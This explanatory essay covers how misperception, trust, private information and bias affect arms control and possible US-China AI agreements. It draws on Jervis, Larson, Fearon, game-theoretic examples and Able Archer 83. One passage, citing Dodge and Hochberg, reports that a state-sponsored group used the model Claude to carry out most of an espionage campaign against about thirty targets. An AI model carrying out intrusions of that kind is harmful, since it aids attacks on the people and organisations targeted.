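# How policymakers' perception, judgement and expertise shape international agreements on AI and arms control

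## What a misperception is, and when it can prevent an agreement

In arms control, states, usually rivals, agree to limit the weapons they build, test, deploy or use. The best-known examples are the treaties that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated during the Cold War. More recently, governments have begun to discuss agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), particularly frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Such talks are slow and often fail, and scholars disagree about why. Some think the people involved misread rivals, trust their own forecasts too much or do not understand the technology. Others think that officials usually understood each other well enough, but wanted incompatible things or had sound reasons for distrust. The disagreement matters because better information can make an agreement possible only if bad information was preventing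 it.

### The people and the stages

A leader decides whether to negotiate, drawing on a small circle of advisers and on intelligence analysts, who estimate what the rival has and what it wants. If talks open, a delegation of diplomats, military officers and technical specialists drafts a text with its counterpart. Much of the drafting concerns verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether the parties keep the agreement. Each state then formally binds itself by ratifying the agreement. In many countries a legislature has to approve first, and in the United States a treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present. After ratification, analysts and inspectors monitor compliance, and leaders decide how to respond to apparent cheating.

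A wrong judgement can do damage at any of these stages, even when the person who makes it may have colleagues who know better. The political scientist Robert Jervis gives an example in *Psychology and Security*. During last-minute bargaining at the Moscow summit of 1972, Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's chief foreign-policy adviser, agreed to what he thought was a minimal expansion of Soviet missile silos. The change allowed a new generation of much deadlier missiles. Experts on the American delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) would have told him this, but he had not kept them informed. Jervis believes the American government spends at least as much time negotiating internally as it does with other countries.

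A mistaken official therefore does not automatically produce a mistaken decision by the state. *The Behavioral Revolution and International Relations*, by Hafner-Burton, Haggard and colleagues, treats the step from individual to collective decisions as an open problem. Earlier research on "group think" described groups that amplify their members' errors. But governments also design institutions partly to catch such errors, by making information easier to obtain and giving competing views a hearing. In Moscow, Kissinger bypassed an institution of this kind.

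### What counts as a misperception

*War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) uses the term broadly, to cover wrong inferences, miscalculations of consequences, and misjudgements about how others will react to one's policies. Kissinger's error over the silos was a miscalculation of consequences, and Germany's expectation in July 1914 that Britain would stay neutral was a misjudgement about a reaction. Economists often use the term more narrowly. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) defines a misperception as a faulty observation of what an adversary did. It uses "mistrust" for uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities, and "misunderstanding" for uncertainty about what the adversary has seen or how far it trusts you. Acemoglu and Wolitzky remark that Jervis wrote mostly about what they call mistrust, even though his titles refer to misperception.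 The broad sense is more useful for negotiations, because officials worry more about what a rival will do after signing than about what it has already done.

Even the broad sense of misperception leaves out several things that look like it from outside. One is a lack of information. An intelligence agency that does not know how many missiles a rival has, and reports a wide range, has not misperceived anything. Misperception occurs if someone lacking that information becomes confident in a wrong number.

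Posturing is harder to spot. A minister who publicly accuses a rival of bad faith but privately doubts the charge has not misperceived anything, yet the speeches look the same as those of a minister who believes it. Jervis points out that historians have to separate what statesmen believed from what they wanted others to think they believed. He adds that some statesmen may have had no clear view at the start and formed one later to fit what they had already done.

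Conflicts of interest can produce the same escalating hostility as misperceptions. Relations between the United States and Japan worsened through the 1930s until the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Each side often misread the other, but Jervis argues that their exchange of threats mostly revealed how incompatible their goals already were, since Japan would risk defeat rather than give up dominance in China and the United States would fight rather than allow it. Even if each government had understood the other's intentions perfectly, they would not have reached an agreement.

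Last, a reasonable judgement can turn out wrong. An adviser who puts the chance of a rival cheating at 90% may have the odds right even if the rival keeps its word, and one case cannot show whether the estimate was sound. A judgement can also turn out right without being better reasoned than the alternatives. Soon after Hitler took power, Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, correctly concluded that Germany would rearm as fast as it could to overturn the status quo. Jervis doubts that he had better evidence or reasoning than the colleagues who disagreed with him. One can judge a perception by whether it matched the facts or by whether the person reasoned well from the available evidence, and the two tests often give different results. A misperception is a perception that does not match the facts. Many misperceptions involve no cognitive bias, which is a failure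 of reasoning that skews judgement in a predictable direction.

Comparing beliefs with the facts also assumes that somebody knows the facts. Jervis writes that a state's intentions may be impossible to establish even after the event, with every relevant record open. Historians still disagree about whether Britain read Germany correctly before 1914. Scholars also study conflicts more than quiet relationships, so they know little about how accurately friendly governments perceive each other. Jervis suspects that many of these governments stay friendly more through routine than through insight. *Misperception and the Causes of War* (Levy, 1983) discusses the same difficulties, with particular attention to how to identify a misperception and how to show that it had any effect.

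Whether a misperception affected the outcome matters most here, because officials can be badly wrong and still reach an agreement. Nixon and Kissinger believed that arms control mattered more to Moscow than to Washington, so they thought they could demand concessions in return, above all Soviet pressure on North Vietnam. According to Jervis, the Soviets did not make those concessions. The arms talks still went ahead, improved relations and helped with other disputes, notably over Berlin. A misperception prevented an agreement only if there was a possible agreement that both sides preferred to none, and at least one side would have chosen differently with a more accurate belief.

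### The security dilemma and the arithmetic of trust

Beliefs matter most in the security dilemma, where what one state does for its own safety makes another less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states seldom have such an option. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) illustrates this with the naval rivalry before the First World War. Sir Edward Grey, the British Foreign Secretary, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while British naval superiority would not let Britain conquer Germany. But Germany had its own reason for concern, because the British navy could seize German colonies and trade in any quarrel. Britain could not have the fleet it needed for defence without threatening others.

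Two states in this position may both prefer mutual restraint and still fail to get it, because each will restrain itself only if it expects the other to do so. Theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each run off after a hare. Suppose two governments are deciding whether to hold back a weapon or a line of AI development, and each values the outcomes as follows. The numbers are invented, and only the differences between them matter.

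| A government's own choice | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 4 | 0 |
| Racing | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the rival restrains itself. Restraint is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint is worth more when 4p is greater than p + 2, or when p is greater than 2/3. A government that prefers joint restraint to any other outcome can therefore still sensibly refuse it if it thinks the rival is only 60 per cent likely to reciprocate.

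Suppose the true probability is 4/5 but the government believes it is 1/2. By its estimate, restraint is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so it races. At the true probability, restraint is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so the government loses a good agreement even though it reasoned correctly from its mistaken belief. A government that makes the opposite error, believing 4/5 when the truth is 1/2, restrains itself and averages 2, when racing would have averaged 2.5. Jervis classes British policy towards Hitler as an error of this second kind. Many in Britain thought that needless fear had helped to cause the First World War, and they tended to see an aggressor as an insecure state with limited grievances.

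The probability p depends on what the rival chooses, and the rival is making the same calculation. Acemoglu and Wolitzky therefore assume that each player is either "normal", with preferences like those in the table, or "bad", meaning that it races whatever happens. With these payoffs, a normal government will race if it thinks the other is more than 1/3 likely to be bad, because p would then be below 2/3 even if every normal rival showed restraint. If the other government knows about this suspicion, it expects racing and races as well. Racing can therefore be the only stable outcome even when both governments are normal and the second trusts the first completely. Below that level of suspicion, joint restraint is possible but not certain, because two governments that each expect the other to race will still both race.

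Their general version sets the payoff from joint peace at 1 and from joint conflict at 0. It defines g as the payoff from acting aggressively against a peaceful rival, and l as the loss from staying peaceful against an aggressive one. The threshold is then l / (l + 1 − g). The table above corresponds to g = 1/2 and l = 1, which gives 2/3 again. The threshold, and so the need for trust, rises when the loss from betrayal is larger or when the payoff from exploiting a restrained rival is closer to the payoff from cooperating with it.

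If racing against a restrained rival is worth 5 instead of 3, a government's beliefs about its rival no longer affect its best choice. Racing is then worth 3p + 2 and restraint is still worth 4p, so restraint would be better only if p were greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a government certain of its rival's restraint does better by racing, getting 5 rather than 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a conflict between individual and joint interest. In a single round, correcting every false belief officials hold about each other would not produce restraint unless the payoffs also changed. Jervis notes that indefinite repetition can change them, because a state that exploits its rival today gives up later cooperation, and the game then comes to resemble the stag hunt.

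Verification also changes payoffs. Suppose that, in the original game, inspectors give early warning of cheating, so the betrayed side can respond in time and gets 1 instead of 0. Restraint is now worth 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1, which beats p + 2 once p is greater than 1/2. The government that wrongly put the chance of its rival's restraint at 1/2 would clearly have refused before, but is now indifferent, and the slightest further reassurance would persuade it to join. It still misperceives its rival but needs less trust to cooperate. Jervis argues more generally that inspection eases the dilemma when each side is ready to cooperate if it expects the other to, and that splitting a large bargain into small steps has a similar effect because each betrayal then does little harm.

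The same cushion doesn't make restraint the better choice in the game where exploitation yields 5. The expected payoff from restraint rises to 3p + 1, but racing still yields 3p + 2, which is always one point more. To change that, inspections would have to reduce the cheater's gain, for instance by exposing a violation before it brings any advantage. This resembles the standard of "adequate verification", which requires inspectors to detect cheating before it becomes militarily significant.

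These calculations assume that officials are working from the right table of outcomes. Jervis found a British army memorandum of 1903 in which W. G. Nicholson compared the possible outcomes of building railways to Seistan, on the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson considered what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both did, and concluded in favour of building. He never mentioned that neither might build. Without that outcome, even an accurate estimate of Russian intentions could not have led him to favour restraint.

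In real negotiations people also argue about whether the crucial number is 3 or 5. Jervis describes two models of how wars begin. In the spiral model, states with reconcilable aims frighten each other into conflict. In the deterrence model, an aggressor attacks because it underestimates the will of others to resist. He thinks supporters of the two models mostly disagree about what a particular adversary wants. Someone who thinks a rival is frightened will seek reassurance and inspections, while someone who thinks it is predatory will seek strength. Jervis (1999) similarly argues in *Realism, Neoliberalism, and Cooperation* that realists, who stress competition for security in a world without a common authority, and neoliberals, who expect more from institutions, disagree more about how much conflict is unnecessary than about how much there is.

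### Larson's missed opportunities

The political scientist Deborah Welch Larson has made the fullest case that much of it was. In *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, Larson (1997) calls a failed negotiation a missed opportunity if there was at least one alternative that the parties "preferred or would have preferred to nonagreement". This is a low bar, because the agreement need not have been fair, lasting or the best available.

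Her argument starts from the claim that states often fail to cooperate even though their preferences are compatible. This directly contradicts what she calls hard-core realism, the view that states compete for arms, territory and influence because their interests conflict. In terms of the example, she holds that many failed negotiations were instances of the game with the 3 in it.

The next premise is that policymakers cannot see motives and so infer them from behaviour. Larson argues that they often infer wrongly, in ways that social psychology helps to explain. An official who becomes distrustful as a result may dismiss a cooperative signal or proposal that ought to have changed his mind. If he does, a concession that should have raised the estimate from 1/2 to 4/5 leaves it at 1/2. The conclusion is that the officials would have taken an agreement that was open to them if they had drawn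 better inferences.

She thinks some distrust has causes other than psychology. A prudent government will ask whether its rival has an interest in keeping an agreement and what its record is, and may have good reason for distrust. Leaders may also encourage fear of a foreign enemy because it legitimises their rule or foreign policy. A leader who does this may already see the rival clearly, so advice on how to read the rival better would not help.

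In *Anatomy of Mistrust*, Larson applied the argument to five possible turning points in US-Soviet relations. She concluded that the two governments' goals were often complementary and that they should have been able to reach agreement. She thought their failures to do so contributed to the bankruptcy of the Soviet Union, serious damage to the American economy and the spread of nuclear weapons.

The argument depends most on the premise about preferences, which is also the hardest to check. The words "would have preferred" cover agreements that nobody at the time was known to want, and leaders rarely write down the terms they would have accepted from a rival they did not believe. Her starting point is still respectable. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, observes that arms control as a whole rests on the theory that wars can occur because states fail to realise the cooperation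 their interests entail. He means "realise" in both senses, to understand and to put into practice.

The same essay contains the most awkward fact for Larson. Arms control made unprecedented progress as the Soviet system liberalised under Mikhail Gorbachev, and enormous obstacles from the Brezhnev years vanished. Jervis credits internal Soviet change more than technology, clever proposals or the balance of power. If agreement came when Soviet aims changed, the earlier aims were presumably part of the problem. But the timing does not settle whether those aims or mistaken beliefs had prevented agreement, because Gorbachev's reforms also gave Americans new evidence about Soviet intentions, so beliefs and preferences changed together. Elsewhere Jervis doubts that more American conciliation would have ended the Cold War sooner and thinks it might at most have brought a temporary détente. Larson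 could accept much of that, because a temporary limit on missiles that both sides preferred to no limit would still count as an opportunity by her definition.

### Failure without bias

A different challenge is that leaders can miss good bargains that are available without being biased. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks what stops rational leaders from finding a settlement that both sides would prefer to war. Suppose two states dispute $100. War would cost each of them $20 and give each an even chance of winning the full amount, so it is worth $30 to each. Both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if state A would win with probability w, and war costs A and its opponent a and b as shares of the prize, both sides prefer any settlement that gives A a share between w − a and w + b, as long as neither likes gambling. This range exists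 because war is costly.

Fearon argues that ignorance alone cannot explain a failure to agree, because leaders could ask each other. But each side has private information about its strength and willingness to fight, and an incentive to misrepresent it. If claiming to be resolute brings better terms, the irresolute will claim it too, and a sensible listener learns nothing from the claim. Fearon's example is July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Berlin discounted the warning, and Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". A Russia that meant to back down would have said much the same thing, so Berlin's disbelief was reasonable, but it was disastrously wrong. To be believed, a government has to do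 something that a bluffer would be unwilling to do, such as mobilising troops, and such acts can bring war closer.

His other main mechanism is the commitment problem: both sides would prefer a bargain to fighting, but at least one would later have an incentive to break it, and no authority can enforce it. This problem involves no false belief, and each side may foresee the other's incentive exactly. The same problem arises in the game where exploitation has a payoff of 5.

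Fearon wrote about war, but his reasoning needs only a small extension to cover arms agreements. Negotiators know their own programmes better than the other side does, and they gain by overstating their reluctance to sign. They may also doubt that either government will keep a promise once a decisive advantage is in reach. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both mechanisms to the period before one state develops artificial superintelligence, and rates the second, the commitment problem, as more dangerous. On that view, understanding the rival better would do little for an AI agreement without some means of enforcement.

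Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) presents the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model, which explains how states that seek only security can be drawn into competition. The arithmetic above supports this, since the two sides in the table can end up racing even though neither makes a mistake in reasoning. Andrew Kydd, who put the spiral model into mathematical form, concluded that tragic spirals between states that want only security are probably a small share of observed conflicts, especially as information improves. He accordingly reads the early Cold War as a conflict between a United States that wanted security and a Soviet Union that may have been expansionist. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that his result depends on the game being played once. When the game repeats and neither side knows what the other saw, needless conflict can remain quite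 likely even as the chance of misreading any single action shrinks towards zero.

The rationalist objection therefore concerns only the cause of misperception. Fearon accepts that Germany misperceived Russia in 1914, but disputes the need for a psychological explanation of the error. Training negotiators to correct their biases would help on Larson's account, but on Fearon's they need ways to make honest statements hard to fake and to penalize broken promises.

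### Evidence that could separate the accounts

Fearon offers one test, based on the economist John Harsanyi's principle that two fully rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate. If officials who have read the same files disagree about a rival, private information cannot be the reason. Their disagreement does not prove bias, however, because people also differ in how well they handle complicated problems, which Fearon classes as bounded rationality.

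Hafner-Burton and colleagues think the Iraq War of 2003 meets the condition. They judge that the Clinton and Bush administrations had much the same information about Iraq but held very different beliefs. Members of the Bush administration expected Iraqis to greet American troops as liberators and planned too little for what followed. The comparison is suggestive but imperfect, because the attacks of September 2001 came between the two periods and may have changed how much risk American leaders would tolerate, which would be a change in their preferences rather than their beliefs.

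By contrast, Fearon traces the 1904 war between Russia and Japan largely to information that Japan had and Russia lacked. Japan had a far better intelligence service and knew what a decade of reform had done for its untested army. The war looks like a case of mutual optimism, or at least of Russian arrogance, because Russian leaders were almost certain of victory while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. Together, the two estimates added up to well over 100 percent. Most European observers shared the Russian view. The main exception was Britain, which knew more about the Japanese forces because it had recently become Japan's ally. Missing information is a good explanation when outsiders who have the facts judge better than those who don't.

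Another test is whether officials respond differently to friendly speeches and to concessions that a hostile state would avoid. Someone reasoning well should discount the speeches and take the concessions seriously. If officials dismiss both equally, that supports Larson's account. The same test applies to threats. Hafner-Burton and colleagues describe Saddam Hussein as impervious to repeated American signals that war was coming unless he credibly revealed that he had dismantled his weapons of mass destruction. But he may also have had reasons to keep other enemies uncertain about those weapons, which would be the kind of incentive to misrepresent that Fearon describes. Distinguishing misperception from this incentive requires records of what he believed in private.

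Finally, one can look at the direction of errors across many judgements. Missing information should make officials too suspicious in some cases and too trusting in others, while a bias should push most of their errors the same way. The comparison has to use officials' stated beliefs, because their choices can look biased even when their beliefs are accurate. In the worked example, a government loses 1 point by racing needlessly against a restrained rival and 2 points by holding back against a rival that races, so even with perfectly accurate beliefs it will often race against a rival that would have held back. Diplomatic history seldom provides enough recorded estimates about comparable situations to make this comparison. Researchers have therefore turned to experiments, where they can give every participant the same facts. Hafner-Burton and colleagues acknowledge two standing criticisms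 of that work, that the findings may not replicate and that they may not hold outside the experiment.

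## How governments judge a rival's intentions

Officials infer a rival's intentions from what it does, says and builds. Psychologists have described several errors that make officials more likely to see a rival as hostile. When two governments are watching each other, one side's errors also reinforce the other's.

### How a defensive act comes to look hostile

Suppose a government installs missile defences because it fears attack. A state that plans to strike first might also install them, to protect itself from retaliation. Say the government's rival initially puts the chance that it is aggressive at 20 per cent. An aggressive government would build the defences 90 per cent of the time and a frightened one 60 per cent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, then puts the chance of aggression at (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6), or about 27 per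 cent. The estimate rises only slightly because a frightened government is also likely to build the defences.

People often neglect that alternative explanation. They tend to attribute other people's conduct to character and underrate circumstances, which psychologists call the attribution error. In 1967 Edward Jones and Victor Harris had American students read essays about Fidel Castro and guess the writers' real opinions. Even when told that the writers had been assigned a side, the students guessed that those who wrote pro-Castro essays liked Castro more than those who wrote anti-Castro ones. An official who makes this mistake might think a frightened state would build missile defences only 20 per cent of the time. The same formula then puts the chance that the rival is bad at 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.16), or about 53 per cent. In the worked example of the assurance game, a government that wanted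 joint restraint would still race if it put that chance above one third. The official's estimate is well above that threshold, although an accurate one would be below it.

A state's defences may also harm a rival, for instance by weakening the rival's ability to retaliate. Intentionality bias is the tendency to take such a result as proof that somebody intended it. The philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme and says he does not care how it affects the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82 per cent said the chairman had harmed it intentionally, but when the programme helped, only 23 per cent said he had helped intentionally, although his attitude was the same. Knobe was studying how people use the word "intentionally", so his result is at most weak evidence of how a defence ministry interprets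 a missile deployment.

Meanwhile, the government that built the defences thinks its purpose is obvious. Jervis, in *Deterrence and Perception*, observes that statesmen know how hard it is to read others but generally believe their own intentions are clear, especially when they have no wish to expand. Psychologists call this the illusion of transparency. Such a government sees no need to reassure anyone. If its rival responds by building more missiles, the government assumes the rival knows it is not under threat and concludes that the missiles are for attack. Each side then has what looks like good evidence that the other is hostile.

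Third parties can misread a government just as badly. During a dispute with Japan in 1907 and 1908, President Theodore Roosevelt made the situation sound tense, expecting Britain to restrain the Japanese. British officials concluded instead that Washington needed the warning. The head of the Foreign Office thought the president was "playing a very dangerous game" and was glad that Roosevelt was dealing with the cool-headed Japanese. Jervis suggests that every government should have an office to work out how others see it, and notes that the British tried something similar, with some success, during the Second World War.

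### Do most biases favour hawks?

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon claimed that most known biases favour hawkish decisions. They proposed this "directionality" hypothesis in a 2007 magazine article and expanded it in *Hawkish Biases* (2009). According to Harvard Magazine, they thought the biases lead leaders to exaggerate an adversary's evil intentions, misjudge how the adversary sees them, expect too much from fighting and concede too little in negotiations. A leader choosing between a hawkish adviser and a dovish one would therefore tend to find the hawk more convincing than the evidence warrants.

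For this to be true, people must make the errors reliably, the errors must favour hawks on balance, and leaders must make them too, despite their experience and their staff. There is decent evidence that people make the errors. In a passage reproduced by Econlib, Kahneman and Renshon describe experiments in which people overestimated how well others could read them. Players in a truth-telling game overestimated how obvious their lies were. Witnesses to a staged emergency thought their concern showed when it did not. Negotiators overestimated how well the other side understood their preferences, even when they had a reason to hide them.

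The direction of the errors is much less certain. Writing for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan complained that Kahneman and Renshon never checked whether each bias on their list could also favour doves, though he describes himself as probably more dovish than either of them. He also thinks they missed a bias that would have helped their case, since standing up for one's country sounds better than swallowing one's pride.

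Caplan's exercise gives a mixed result for the illusion of transparency. Kahneman and Renshon are right that the illusion leads a peaceful government to offer too little reassurance, but it also leads a determined government to do too little to show its determination. Many Japanese leaders expected the United States to fight only a limited war after Pearl Harbor, and Hitler expected Britain to make peace once Poland had fallen. According to Jervis, British and American leaders never addressed these expectations because they knew their own outlooks so well that they assumed others did too. Seeing themselves through their enemies' eyes would have led them to make firmer threats. Governments also do not always make the attribution error. In the 1930s, British governments attributed too much of Hitler's conduct to Germany's circumstances.

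The evidence is thinnest for leaders. Kahneman and Renshon cite a war game in which the players who made unprovoked attacks were especially likely to be overconfident, but the players were volunteers from around Cambridge, Massachusetts. Holding office might weaken or strengthen such errors. Even if the whole argument held, it would not show that a hawk is wrong about a particular rival, because a suspicious official facing a real aggressor reaches the right answer even if he reasons badly. The biases justify checking a hostile reading against alternatives, but not assuming it is false.

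### What leaders and analysts look at

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) uses archives to compare how leaders and intelligence agencies assessed their adversaries' intentions. Keren Yarhi-Milo is a political scientist who had done intelligence work in the Israeli military. Her cases were the Carter administration's view of the Soviet Union as détente collapsed, the Reagan administration's view of it as the Cold War ended, and British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War.

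Yarhi-Milo tested three explanations of how observers judge a rival's intentions. The capabilities thesis holds that they infer intentions from the rival's weapons. The behaviour thesis holds that they look at costly actions, such as sending troops abroad or accepting binding limits. Her own selective attention thesis holds that what observers notice depends on their expectations and the organisation they work for. *In the Eye of the Beholder* drew on 30,000 documents and intelligence reports and found strong support for selective attention and mixed support for the other two.

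In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, Yarhi-Milo says leaders rely on vivid information, above all one-on-one meetings, and often ignore their own experts. Intelligence analysts concentrate on factors such as military capability. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed like a man who would keep his word. Reagan also formed a favourable view of Gorbachev in person, and his judgement turned out much better than Chamberlain's. The Soviet nuclear arsenal was near its largest at the time, so an analyst who considered only weapons would have had little reason to agree with him.

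In Fearon's account, a sensible government discounts words that a liar could also say and waits for actions that a liar would be unlikely to take. Yet leaders in these cases gave great weight to friendly conversations, which a liar could easily hold. Analysts inferred intentions from capabilities, and anyone who does this will tend to treat a frightened state's build-up like an aggressor's, which makes a security dilemma worse. The three cases all concern American or British observers, so they cannot show whether Soviet or Chinese leaders and analysts also rely on different kinds of evidence.

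### Able Archer 83

The best-known story of a defensive act misread as hostile is about Able Archer 83, a NATO command-post exercise in November 1983 in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for going to nuclear war. In the exercise's scenario, war began in Yemen, with further fighting between the superpowers' clients in Syria and Iran, and Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway then fell to a Soviet offensive (Miles, 2021, *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*).

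In the older account, NATO thought the purpose of the exercise was obvious, but Soviet leaders feared that it was cover for a real attack. They had already set up an intelligence effort, Project RYaN, to look for signs of one. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war not once*, which draws on the historian Nate Jones's book, reports that Leonard Perroots, an American general, received warnings that the Soviet Union had gone on high nuclear alert. He did not respond, which may have prevented an accidental nuclear war. In the journal *Survival*, Gordon Barrass drew lessons from the episode for handling other tense situations. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017), a letter replying to him, found his argument compelling but used a declassified US Air Force report to show that he had the dates of the exercise wrong.

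In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles found that Project RYaN was nowhere near operational at the time and that the Warsaw Pact's observers watched the exercise calmly. If so, the project could hardly have frightened the Soviet leadership, as it supposedly did. Torigian's review of the article, *Article Review 1024* (2021), opens with other famous Cold War anecdotes that are probably false, such as Khrushchev banging his shoe at the United Nations.

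American experts with access to secret files also disagreed about whether Soviet leaders had been terrified. An intelligence estimate of May 1984 concluded that the leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. In 1990 a presidential advisory board reviewed the episode, using some later material, and thought the United States might have unknowingly put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger.

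Miles's evidence that fear of the Able Archer exercise did not bring Moscow close to launching a war is stronger than the evidence that it did. Some Soviet units could still have raised their readiness, since armed forces take precautions against events their leaders consider unlikely. Able Archer is therefore weak evidence that ordinary misperception nearly caused a nuclear war. If Miles is right, the clearest misperception was the Western belief that the Soviets had panicked.

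### The case that America imagined the AI race

Many American officials believe that China is racing the United States to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop it first, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title. Such beliefs matter even if they are false. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders think the technology can do. A government might attack a rival to stop it from gaining the ability to launch a disarming first strike, even if that ability was never technically possible.

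Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University concluded in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of China racing to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him with approval. It adds that neither the United States nor China has adopted the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China.

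The evidence about China comes mostly from its plans and its spending. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, notes that the government's main blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI applications through industry and never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions only exploring "development paths" for general AI. Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state-led push would need. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies with AGI ambitions, raised about $2 billion from funding rounds and a stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. Writing in The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke report that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is close.

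American companies had reasons to promote the story of an AI race with China whether or not they believed it. In 2017, according to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later decided it was a sales pitch. Opponents of a Californian safety bill warned in 2024 that it would let China take the lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) suggests that the story survives because it suits companies that dislike oversight and politicians who like simple narratives, and cites Kahneman and Renshon on why audiences are receptive. Rendall and colleagues think some promoters are sincere and others may be inflating the threat, so misperception can explain only the sincere promoters' claims.

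A false belief that a rival is racing could also cause a race. If Chinese leaders conclude that the United States is racing for permanent dominance, they may feel forced to race as well. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai said the American Action Plan had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

The people making this case overlap a good deal, so their agreement counts for less than it seems to. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the paper behind the Transformer article, and two of Rendall's three authors also wrote *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which casts doubt on whether a race is under way. Public plans are also weak evidence, because a government racing in secret could easily fake them. Spending is harder to fake, but comparing single companies leaves out state finance, such as the trillion-yuan investment announced by the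 Bank of China and cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

China's restraint may reflect its limited resources. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If so, China might start racing once it has more of both. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin takes the more cautious view that the competition is real but Washington's understanding of it is incomplete. That view fits this evidence better than calling the race a "fiction".

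### The case that Beijing would exploit an agreement

Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg think Washington underestimates China (*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, 2026). Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They complain that the Action Plan mentions China only twice, and they dismiss an official American hope of "a decent peace" as wishful because peace also depends on China.

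Some analysts argue that the American and Chinese governments want incompatible world orders and that AI is a means of achieving them. In their view, China is investing in military and technological power for aims that include invading Taiwan. If they are right, better mutual understanding would only make the conflict clearer, as it would have done for Japan and the United States in 1941.

Dodge and Hochberg then explain why a government with such aims would still favour AI arms control. First, they argue that China expects to cheat. American courts and agencies enforce treaties against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party can block enforcement in China. They say China has taken the benefits of trade agreements while blocking their enforcement, and they compare it to Germany under the Versailles Treaty and to the Soviet Union. The second reason they give is that China is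 behind in foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which most AI products depend, and in the hardware to run them, so it gains on balance from anything that slows everyone down while it tries to speed up.

In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg see this as an attempt to write the rules, spread technology to China and its allies, and delay the leading country. They also cite a November 2025 disclosure by the American company Anthropic that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of an espionage campaign against about thirty targets, with roughly four successful intrusions. They also point to Chinese buyers' attempts to get restricted American chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg note that Claude, drawing on a conversation with one of them, largely wrote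 the section of their article that contains these examples.

They argue that verification could not fix the bargain because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign without any visible change for an inspector to find. They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, manufacturing tools, cloud access and talent, and to develop AI as fast as possible themselves.

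Much of this does not depend on bias. A government's record is evidence about its future conduct, and it is prudent to ask who gains from a freeze. Dodge and Hochberg's claim about Chinese intentions is harder to assess. They state flatly that Beijing "intends to cheat", based on its behaviour in trade, its type of government and what other regimes did, but they offer no Chinese document or statement about breaking an AI agreement. They also leave little room for evidence that could change their minds. A Chinese refusal to negotiate would suggest a race, and they treat a Chinese offer to negotiate as a manoeuvre. Under Bayes' rule, an observation that is equally likely from a friend or an enemy should not change the estimate of which one a government faces.

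Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument that China is not sprinting towards AGI and Dodge and Hochberg's argument that China would benefit from limits on those who are can both be right. The first lends some support to the second, because a cap on the largest models would do little harm to a country that was concentrating on AI for factories and household appliances. An American negotiator could therefore accept all of Ó hÉigeartaigh's account and still ask what China would be giving up.

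### What Chinese officials and experts say

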